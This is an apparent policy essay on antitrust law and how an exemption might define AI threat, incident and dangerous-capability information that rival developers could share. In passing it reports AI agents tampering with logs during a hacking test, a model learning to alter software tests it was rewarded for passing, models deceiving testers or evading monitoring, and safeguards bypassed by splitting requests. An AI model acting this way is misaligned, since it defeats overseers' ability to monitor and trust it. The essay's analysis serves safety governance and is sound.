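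The three definitions below illustrate such a list, and no legislator has proposed them. They borrow the Act's phrase "information necessary to describe or identify" and, as in the Act, would need a purpose test and a carve-out. In all three, "serious harm" means death, serious injury, or major damage to property or infrastructure.

### Threats to AI models

Trial definition (illustration): an *AI threat indicator* is information necessary to describe or identify:

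- (A) an attempt to copy a model's weights, or other nonpublic information about the model, without authorization
- (B) hidden code, manipulated data or other tampering that makes a model unsafe
- (C) a method of getting past a safeguard against serious harm
- (D) a pattern of queries that appears intended to copy a model's abilities, if the person responsible has used a false identity or evaded a restriction

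Most of this adapts the definition of "unauthorized access" in the U.S. Senate text of the 2026 bill. It includes the copying of weights, the use of "malicious code, a backdoor, manipulated data", and systematic querying "designed to distill, replicate, or reconstruct model capabilities". The bill uses the term to describe a risk, while in a list the same ideas would describe what developer E may send to its rival F.

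The word "designed" would be hard to apply in a list, because E can see a customer's queries but not the customer's plans. Congress faced a similar problem in 2015 with hackers who scan a network before attacking it. The U.S. Code therefore includes unusual communications that "appear to be transmitted for the purpose of" gathering technical information. Item (D) also uses "appear", so E would only have to judge what the queries look like.

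Suppose someone opens a thousand accounts with the same few payment cards and uses each one to ask thousands of similar coding questions. Item (D) would let E send F the network addresses, the signs that link the accounts and a description of the questions. It would not cover a student who saves a year of answers under their own name, or a company that openly runs thousands of test questions to compare models. Item (C) would cover a jailbreak that produces weapons advice but not one that makes a chatbot swear.

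A laboratory that buys conversations from E's genuine customers would also fall outside (D), because it hasn't lied to E or evaded any restrictions. Deleting the condition about false identities and restrictions would include it, but would let E and F share information about almost any heavy user, including a startup that competes with both. The carve-out would also have to exclude customer lists, as the carve-out in the 2026 bill does.

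The trial definition avoids the word "distillation" because techniques change. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that an earlier version of New York's law on advanced AI covered distilled models by name, probably because of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, but lawmakers later removed the reference. CSIS points out that other techniques might also produce small but powerful models, which a law about distillation would miss.

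### Incidents in state and EU law

Legislators have already written several definitions of an AI incident. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the term covers:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury"
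- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

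New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains the same four-part definition. The original definition was broader and, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, covered an event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

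The European Union has a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with its AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, deals with "serious incidents", a term the AI Act defines. CSIS summarises the definition as covering death or serious harm to a person, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

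Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft's definition of an incident with the states' definitions.

| | California and New York | European Union | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must harm have happened? | Yes, unless a model deceives its developer | Yes, but a serious cybersecurity breach is enough | No |
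| Does deceiving the developer count? | Yes, under strict conditions | Not by itself | No |
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days |

None of these definitions would work well in a sharing exemption, because they were written to determine what developers must report. In New York, a large developer that violates its duty to report can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, so lawmakers had good reason to keep the definitions narrow. Sharing under an exemption is voluntary, so a broad definition creates no paperwork. Its drawback is that rivals can discuss more subjects without risking antitrust liability.

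California's narrow definition may not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face at all. Nobody died, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. OpenAI's agents did try to tamper with logs, but this happened during a hacking test, and lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had designed the test to elicit that behavior. The EU code probably would cover the break-in, because it treats cyberattacks as a form of serious cybersecurity breach.

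Trial definition (illustration): an *AI incident indicator* is information necessary to describe or identify:

- (A) an event in which an AI model caused or contributed to serious harm
- (B) the failure of a safeguard against serious harm, whether or not harm followed
- (C) an AI model's evasion of its developer's or operator's controls or monitoring
- (D) the causes of anything in (A) to (C), including the inputs, outputs and training that contributed to it

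The Hugging Face break-in would fall under (C), and OpenAI's explanation of why it happened would fall under (D). If a patient died from a dose that a medical chatbot recommended, (A) would apply, although the 2026 bill would probably not protect a warning about it. An outage that sends E's customers to F for an afternoon would not qualify. An incident in which an AI agent mistakenly deleted a hospital's patient records would qualify, but not one in which it deleted someone's holiday photos.

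Near misses are harder to define. The EU code describes one as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". That works as a prompt for developers looking for patterns, but it is broad, because almost any mistake could have led to something worse. Item (B) depends instead on whether a safeguard failed. If a pharmacist catches the chatbot's fatal dose, E can check its records to see whether its dosage filter should have stopped it. But (B) excludes near misses where E had no safeguard, and those may be the ones F most wants to hear about.

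Item (D) is the loosest part. The EU code also requires an analysis of root causes, including "the inputs used and any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations", but those reports go to regulators, who don't compete with E. When sharing with F, E would have to rely on the word "necessary" to limit what it shares. E could explain that rewarding a model for passing software tests had taught it to alter the tests, but it would rarely need to hand over the full training recipe.

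Incident reports have the beginnings of a standard format. In November 2025 the European Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents, with fields that match the code's requirements, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI* (2025). Developers could adapt the template for sharing reports with each other, leaving out any field for prices or launch dates.

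Reports to governments can't replace a warning from E to F. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its officials may pass them to other parts of government. A competitor will see at most an anonymized summary in a yearly report. California must start producing these yearly reports in 2027, and New York's begin in 2028.

### Why capability findings are hardest

Trial definition (illustration): a *dangerous capability finding* is information necessary to describe or identify:

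- (A) an AI model's ability to give substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or with a cyberattack that could cause serious harm
- (B) an AI model's ability to hide its abilities from testers or escape human control
- (C) a test for such an ability, including any flaw in the test and the conditions needed to interpret or repeat a result
- (D) a safeguard against such an ability, including evidence of how well it works

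(A) covers a model that guides a novice through the hardest steps of making a biological weapon, but not one that explains how vaccines work. If E finds that a test F relies on is faulty, (C) lets E tell F. A high score on an ordinary programming test should fall outside these categories, even though a model that programs well is often better at hacking.

Much depends on the word "substantial", which comes from the 2026 bill. SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a weapon, and excludes information that people can easily find elsewhere. The EU code includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". The same model could meet one of these standards and not another. A model that saves a trained virologist a month of reading might give substantial help, but it hardly lowers the barriers to entry, because the virologist was already past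 them.

The lack of a standard format for capability findings is a bigger problem than the wording. Two companies that hash the same file get the same result, and a firewall can act on that hash regardless of who sent it. A capability finding, by contrast, may be a score, a transcript, or the opinion of biologists who watched someone use the model. Without a standard set of fields, a lawyer can't easily say which details are "necessary".

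The result also depends on how the developer ran the test. In the EU code, "model elicitation" means drawing out everything a model can do. Testers may give the model more time before it answers, connect it to other software, train it further for the task, or use a version with few or no safeguards. They also have to check whether the model is deliberately doing badly. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of these evaluations.

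Suppose E's model answers 15% of the questions in a biology test when it has one attempt and its safeguards are on, but 70% when it has ten attempts, a search tool and no safeguards. F can't interpret either figure without knowing these conditions, so they are "necessary" in the Act's sense. But F can also learn from them how to make its own model perform better, which it couldn't learn from a file hash.

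The remaining difficulty is commercial sensitivity. A model that is unusually good at biology is probably also good at things customers pay for, so F can infer from E's danger score how far ahead E is. Felstead gives projected release dates and pricing plans as examples of commercially sensitive material that safety work might include, and notes that a rival with access to an unreleased model might infer market-sensitive information from it. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only publicly released ones. Felstead sees this as a possible shortcoming, since a warning is more useful before release.

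Capability findings usually become less sensitive with time. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a model. It may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A definition of capability findings would therefore matter most for unreleased models and for details that a developer would redact. A developer may never release some models to customers, and California receives only confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using them internally.

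The EU code even accepts some joint forecasting. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that reaches a new level of risk, and these estimates may draw on "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". A company's estimate reveals a lot about its plans. Combining the estimates hides each company's own, but not very well in a small industry. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. F knows its own estimate, so if it can guess two others, it may be able to work out E's.

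### A biological-risk result before release

Suppose E's safety team drafts the following message to F:

"Our next model, which we trained with 3 × 10²⁷ operations, scored 70% on a test of planning laboratory work with dangerous viruses. Novices with a search engine scored 20%. The model had ten attempts and no safeguards. Our safeguards block 98% of such requests, but users can get past them by splitting a request into small parts. We launch on 12 May."

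The table applies the trial definition to each part, along with the 2015 Act's ban on exchanging "information regarding future competitive planning".

| Part of the message | Must F have it? | What E can remove | Conflict with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | No, because F can test its own model | The figure, or all but a broad range | Possible, because it shows E's progress |
| Score | Yes, with the name of the test and its conditions | Results of unrelated tests | Arguable, because the model is unreleased |
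| Safeguards | Yes, the weakness and how often they work | The design of safeguards that did not fail | Little |
| Launch date | No | All of it | Direct |

The figure for scale causes a second problem, because F knows roughly what computing costs and could use the number of operations to estimate what E spent on training. A plaintiff might call that an exchange of cost information, which neither the 2015 Act nor the 2026 bill protects.

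E should also replace "our next model" with "a model we have tested", because F doesn't need to know whether E plans to sell it. If F needs to know how urgent the problem is, E can say that splitting requests also works on models already on sale, which reveals nothing about E's launch.

After these changes, only the score might still conflict with the ban. E would argue that the score describes an existing model, whereas planning concerns what a company will do. A plaintiff would point to the word "regarding" and say that a rival could learn what is coming from a result for an unreleased product. E's argument is better but not certain to win, and E's lawyers would be reluctant to rely on it for what may be the most urgent warning E ever sends.

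The 2026 bill avoids the dispute by dropping the ban, which also lets E mention 12 May. A drafter could instead keep the ban and add an exception for "facts about an existing model that are reasonably required to describe a dangerous capability". The exception wouldn't cover release dates, prices or customers' names. E's engineers could learn that rule quickly, and F would lose almost nothing, since a launch date doesn't help anyone find a dangerous capability in a different model.

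### Keeping the list current

Any list of AI dangers will age quickly. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A handful of models exceeded that figure when the Act passed, but the experts who led the work on the code's safety chapter cite estimates that hundreds will within a few years. Categories of information may last longer than numerical thresholds, but a list written in 2023 might well have omitted AI agents that pass messages to one another.

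One solution is a catch-all item like the 2015 Act's, which covers "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat" and works from the first day without an official's decision. A similar item would probably do little harm in the category for threats to AI models, because most of what it added would be technical signs of an attack. In the category for capability findings, it could defeat the purpose of the list, since a model's size, speed and training data are all arguably attributes of its dangerous abilities. A drafter should also leave out the 2015 condition that no other law prohibits the disclosure, because it makes it unclear whether the item is exempt from antitrust law.

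Congress could instead let an agency add categories. The 2015 Act does not authorize regulations beyond those it specifically mentions, so the departments' guidance can interpret the list but not extend it. New York's RAISE Act lets a state office consider additional reporting or publication requirements, and the Great American AI Act draft would let the Secretary of Commerce write rules. Those rules would mainly concern developers' obligations, whereas an agency with the power to extend an antitrust exemption would decide which of their conduct is exempt from antitrust law.

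The choice of agency would therefore matter, because the Commerce Department has staff who test AI models but has less reason than the Justice Department to worry about higher prices. Congress could require both to agree before a new category takes effect, and let them add one for six months in an emergency. E would then know whether the category applied before it sent anything, which it couldn't know under a catch-all. But rules take time to make, and the largest developers would have the most staff to argue for the categories they want.

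According to CSIS, an abandoned part of California's SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general propose covering smaller developers, but only the legislature could have approved the change. CSIS calls this process potentially longer, "albeit more democratic".

Scheduled review is the most common method in the newer laws. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update three definitions in SB 53. These definitions concern which models and companies the law covers, and don't include "critical safety incident". New York's yearly reports will include recommended changes to the RAISE Act, and the federal draft requires yearly recommendations on key definitions from 2028. The leaders of the EU code's safety chapter proposed a regular review, such as every two years, with emergency updates only in "very rare and exceptional cases".

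Recommended changes to the list of categories would take effect only if legislators voted for them. An expiry date for the list could force a vote, but the 2015 Act's expiry date led to lapses and short extensions instead of better definitions. A yearly public review without an expiry date seems safer, and it could also show whether companies are using each category.

For capability findings, letting an agency extend the definition with the Justice Department's agreement looks like the best of these options, because a catch-all would cover too much and Congress would probably act too late. For threats, a narrow catch-all is enough. Incidents fall somewhere between the two, but the trial definition's broad item on causes already allows for unforeseen cases.

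### Who should receive a hazardous finding

The 2015 Act's duties to secure an indicator and respect the sender's restrictions are adequate for most threat data, because a stolen list of malicious addresses won't help many criminals. Those duties may be too weak for a transcript in which a model explains how to make a pathogen, since it might greatly help a criminal who stole it.

The internal controls in the 2026 bill only have to limit what a recipient uses the information for. A company could keep E's findings away from its product team and still store them on a poorly protected server. SB 53 has a stricter rule for protecting what developers tell the state about models they use internally. Officials must limit access to people "with a specific need to know the information".

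A drafter could match the recipients to the hazard:

- Any developer of comparable models could receive the warning itself, meaning the type of danger and the name of a test that reveals it.
- Named safety staff at companies with strong security could receive test questions and ways around safeguards.
- Only government laboratories or approved testing bodies could receive the model's dangerous answers. F doesn't need them to check its own model.

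"Strong security" would need its own definition. It could draw on the EU code, which describes non-state attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A company could qualify by showing that it can probably keep out such a team.

Limits on who can receive information create their own antitrust problem, because the largest developers could use them to exclude a smaller rival. The Justice Department approved the energy industry's information exchange in 2000 partly because any eligible firm could join on equal terms, and published security requirements would serve the same purpose here. A startup with twelve employees might still fail to meet them, but it would at least get the basic warning. That warning matters most if the startup plans to publish its model's weights, since it can't take them back.

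An independent tester could avoid much of the difficulty. Felstead discusses a proposal by Alaga and Schuett in which one outside auditor tests every developer's models, and developers promise to pause some of their work if the auditor reports that a rival's model has failed. Felstead warns that these promises may work like an agreement to limit output. The tester could instead run E's biology test on F's model and tell F the result, without either developer promising to pause. F would learn whether its own model is dangerous without seeing E's score, E's launch date or any hazardous answers, although it would have to trust the tester with an unreleased model.

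## The dispute over whether AI developers need an exemption

Careful categories are worth drafting only if AI developers need an exemption. Officials, companies and antitrust experts argued about this for much of 2026, often without saying which kind of cooperation they meant. One developer might warn another about a dangerous model, or the two might agree to slow down. The 2015 Act is a precedent only for the warning, because it protects exchanges of information and help.

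### Sharing, slowing down and the cases in between

Felstead's 2025 paper describes ways for developers to work together without going through a body like the Frontier Model Forum, and most of these involve sharing something.

| Form of cooperation | What E and F would do | Sharing or slowing down? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident sharing | Tell each other about failures and near misses | Sharing |
| Information sharing | Exchange safety methods and ways of measuring results | Sharing |
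| Safety testing | Develop common tests and run them together | Sharing |
| Pooled computing | Give each other access to computers for safety work | Sharing, of equipment |
| Joint models | Build a model for testing other models | Sharing, of work |
| Standard-setting | Adopt common technical standards for safety | Depends on the standard |
| Pauses | Stop development if a model crosses a danger threshold | Slowing down |

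Standards are the hardest to classify. If developers E and F publish a common test for biological risk and leave each other free to ignore the result, they have only shared a method. If they also promise not to release any model that fails, they have agreed to slow down, at least for those models.

In a March 2026 Lawfare article, Felstead suggests that a coordinated pause could be the most practical and useful safety measure available, but warns that a court could readily treat it as an agreement to restrict output. Cartels traditionally restrict output by making less of a product so that buyers pay more. Two AI developers that agree to improve their models more slowly cause a similar harm, because their customers get worse products for the same subscription price.

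Felstead's example is OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with and start assisting another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, so it would not cover a company that decided on its own to stop competing. But under the charter, OpenAI would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", which would presumably require the other company's consent. OpenAI could therefore face an antitrust claim for keeping a safety promise. Felstead doubts that this will happen soon, because the charter never defines which projects would qualify.

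Felstead proposes separate legal fixes for sharing and for pauses. For sharing, Congress could add AI to the 2015 Act or copy its exemption. For pauses, it could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a 1984 law on joint research, to allow output limits that demonstrably reduce a risk. Companies could adopt these limits only after a specific trigger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, and only through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. The 2026 bill instead protects both activities in one exemption, without a time limit.

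### Amodei's waiver and OpenAI's reply

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. According to AsiaOne's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), an Associated Press report, Amodei wanted the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. Officials would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but they wouldn't have to attend.

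A waiver for conversations could cover negotiation as well as information sharing. Suppose E asks F, "If we stopped training for three months, would you?" That question opens a negotiation without giving F any information about a danger, and an answer of yes may complete an agreement to slow down. The 2015 Act has no category for such a message, so if Amodei wanted a waiver for this kind of conversation, even a narrow one, the Act is a poor precedent.

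OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by contrast, said the company did not believe it had to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. On 15 September its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told a briefing in Washington that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver and cited the airline industry as a precedent for companies helping each other on safety, according to *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal.

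Both companies could be right if they meant different things. Few people would object to airlines sharing reports of near misses, but airlines that agreed to fly fewer routes would be a cartel, even if fewer flights meant fewer crashes. Lehane's example supports the view that E needs no waiver to warn F, but it doesn't show that companies could agree to slow down together without one.

OpenAI's confidence is also limited evidence of what the law allows. A company that has already spent weeks working with its rivals is unlikely to announce that it needed permission first. OpenAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose director had told Congress three months earlier that its members avoided discussing how to counter distillation. Perhaps OpenAI's lawyers are bolder than the Forum's, or perhaps OpenAI's work with its rivals concerned a different subject.

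### The objections from officials and critics

At a Georgetown University event on 15 September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters, in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

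He argues that regulation and an antitrust exemption each make the other more dangerous to customers. Suppose a new law requires every developer of advanced models to pay for months of outside testing. E and F can afford it, but a startup may give up. If Congress then lets E and F agree on how fast to improve their models, no newcomer is left to undercut the agreement.

This argument is strong against an exemption for slowing down but much weaker against one for warnings, since E doesn't keep a startup out of the market by telling F about a jailbreak. It would apply to sharing if the largest developers kept the warnings to themselves, but a rule that lets any comparable developer join would prevent that. The argument also fits OpenAI less well than Anthropic, because OpenAI supported several regulatory proposals that week but said it could do without the exemption.

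The administration made the same accusation more bluntly in its "moat-digging" remark, which was also about a coordinated slowdown and was reported by Law360. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption, because they could collude and stifle competition. President Trump objected for almost the opposite reason, asking why the companies would want regulation that, if strongly implemented, would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Regulation might bankrupt some companies while protecting others, but it can't easily both protect the leading developers from competition and put them out of business.

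None of this shows that the administration opposes sharing. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation of American models and promised to help the private sector "better coordinate against such attacks". Companies can do much of this coordination by sharing information, without agreeing to refuse the same customers.

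Critics outside government have also attacked the request. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), an article in Washington Monthly, calls it "a ruse" but proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. If companies can hold useful talks without an exemption, as OpenAI also maintains, the request looks less necessary. It could still be honest, because a cautious lawyer would ask for an exemption even if the company expected to win every case, for the same reason that companies wanted one for cyber threat data before 2015.

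### Whether ordinary antitrust law can cope

Evan Miller, an antitrust specialist at the law firm V&E, thinks the argument over an exemption has obscured what developers can already do. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller writes that developers can work together on safety through several existing routes, with different degrees of protection and oversight.

Most of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November also opposed an exemption. But the Chamber had asked them about companies agreeing to slow or coordinate "the rollout of new capabilities". An expert who opposes an exemption for such agreements might still accept one for a warning about a virus.

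Their reasons varied. One expected that a standard-setting organisation could operate within current law. Another pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A third wanted the government to regulate advanced AI directly, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. Regulation would avoid much of the antitrust problem. If the law makes both E and F wait 60 days before a release, they don't need an agreement with each other to do so. Companies can also lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has long held that antitrust law does not punish joint lobbying, even for rules that reduce competition.

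One reply raised a Supreme Court case that could defeat a safety defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a professional society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Court rejected this justification because courts applying the rule of reason judge an agreement by its effect on competition, and the society was in effect arguing that competition itself was harmful.

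E and F would face the same difficulty if they defended a pause by saying that competition pushes them to release unsafe models. They might do better by arguing that a joint test helps each of them sell a safer product, since a better product is a benefit to competition. That argument works for sharing a test but less well for a pause, which leaves customers without the product for a while.

The expert who raised the case concluded that the agencies should issue guidance, partly because guidance is easier to amend or withdraw than a statute. But agencies can't overrule the Supreme Court. If the expert reads the case correctly, guidance that accepted safety as an excuse for a slowdown could encourage companies to make agreements that a court would later condemn. The case therefore supports a statute better than it supports guidance, assuming Congress wants to allow joint slowdowns at all.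 Nobody has to resolve this question before E sends F a technical warning, because a warning doesn't usually restrain competition.

### The guidelines withdrawn in 2024

The Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, the source of the 2014 statement's test, explained how the agencies would analyse joint projects in general and described "safety zones" for projects unlikely to harm competition.

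The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, saying that they relied on outdated policy statements and failed to address fast-changing technologies such as AI. Ferguson, then an ordinary FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, as did Melissa Holyoak, who objected that the agencies had neither offered a replacement nor indicated that they planned one. Felstead takes Ferguson's dissent as a sign that the FTC might now be willing to write new guidelines. Ferguson's later remarks don't rule that out, since guidance only explains the law, while an exemption changes it.

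The two agencies asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026. In one response, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research and advocacy group, asked for a safe harbor covering AI security issues, such as attacks on models, and AI safety issues, such as hallucination and model behavior that drifts over time. It also asked the agencies to update their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which they had expressly left in force when they withdrew the guidelines. That statement covers threat signatures and internet addresses but gives little guidance to developers that want to discuss jailbreaks or poisoned training data.

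The limits the group endorses show which kind of cooperation it has in mind. It quotes Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, who would deny the safe harbor to naked agreements (those that do nothing except restrict competition) on price, output, wages or customers. Abbott would also exclude restraints unrelated to a project's legitimate aims and exchanges of sensitive information that the project doesn't need. E's warning to F would usually stay within these limits, but an agreement to pause might count as a naked agreement on output unless it was part of a wider joint project that needed it.

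No replacement for the guidelines seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and the Chamber's experts were still asking for one in mid-November. Restoring the old text would probably not satisfy AI developers. In June 2023, when the old guidelines were still in force, Anthropic asked regulators to explain which safety coordination antitrust law permits.

### What registration and review letters can do

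The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already covers some AI safety work. Its definition of a joint venture includes theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing, and collecting and exchanging research information. If E and F set up a project to find out why models deceive their testers, much of their work could qualify.

Courts judge a qualifying project under the rule of reason, and the companies are protected from triple damages if they have notified the government. A court can also make a plaintiff who brought a frivolous case pay the companies' legal fees.

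The statute does not exempt the project from antitrust law, though, and customers can still sue. It also suits planned research better than urgent warnings. E has no time to negotiate a joint venture when it discovers that anyone can remove the safeguards from F's model. And the law excludes agreements to restrict output, so E and F can't protect a pause by registering it. Felstead's amendment would remove that obstacle.

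A business review letter is more flexible because companies can ask the Justice Department about almost any plan, including a pause. E and F could describe the trigger, the longest possible delay and who would attend their meetings. The Department might tell them to drop a clause, or say that it had no present intention to sue. One of the Chamber's experts thought such a letter "well suited" to AI safety but doubted that today's agencies would perform well. Another stressed that answers should be prompt.

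A letter works best for a standing arrangement. E and F could get one for a sharing programme with fixed categories and then send hundreds of warnings under it, as the energy industry planned to do in 2000. Getting a separate letter for each new danger would be much harder. The procedure also covers only proposed conduct, so it wouldn't retrospectively clear the weeks of work Lehane described. Since the Department publishes its letters, E and F would also have to explain their plan without revealing how to misuse a model.

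| | Agency guidance | Registered joint research | Business review letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it help with sharing? | Yes | Yes, as part of a research project | Yes |
| Can it help with slowing down? | Only if a court would accept the justification | No | Yes, if the Department agrees |
| Can customers still sue? | Yes | Yes, but for actual damages | Yes |
| Can customers still win triple damages? | Yes | No, for conduct that the companies disclosed | Yes |

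These routes may be enough for ordinary warnings, because companies face little risk of losing a case over sharing them, and guidance could reassure most lawyers. An agreement to slow down carries a real risk of losing in court, and a letter from the Justice Department wouldn't stop a customer from suing.

### The September lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four customers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in the federal court for the Northern District of California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

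The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which made subscriptions worth less. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on press reports and the executives' own public statements, without leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the essay the day it appeared, and the complaint treats their responses as acceptance.

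The plaintiffs oppose a private agreement among the companies to slow down, which they call a "shortcut" that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. The complaint also doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

The companies have some good defenses. Supporting an essay on social media is very different from promising a rival to delay a particular model until a particular date. Under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behavior by several companies is not enough. Lehane's remarks help the plaintiffs more, because he confirmed that rivals were working together. But he described the work as safety work and named only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the case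 against SpaceXAI is weaker. The plaintiffs would also have to show how much better their chatbots would have been without the alleged agreement, which few experts could estimate convincingly.

The case was still at an early stage on 3 October, when Levine (2026) last described it in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*. The court had not certified a class, and it does not seem to have ruled on the claims since.

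Even so, the suit illustrates a limit of agency guidance, which does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. If the Justice Department and the FTC had announced in August that they welcomed joint safety work and would not challenge it, the same four subscribers could still have filed the same complaint in September.

The suit is much weaker evidence that developers need an exemption for sharing. Its central claim is about the speed of development, and an exemption modeled on the 2015 Act would not have blocked that claim. The 2026 bill might have blocked it, but only if the companies had met the bill's conditions on notice and purpose.

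One part of the complaint could discourage companies that only want to share information. According to Stan, the plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. A judge may well reject this argument, since people often seek legal assurance about lawful conduct. But until one does, a lawyer could worry that asking the Justice Department for a review letter would also look like an admission. E might then decide not to request the letter or send the warning.
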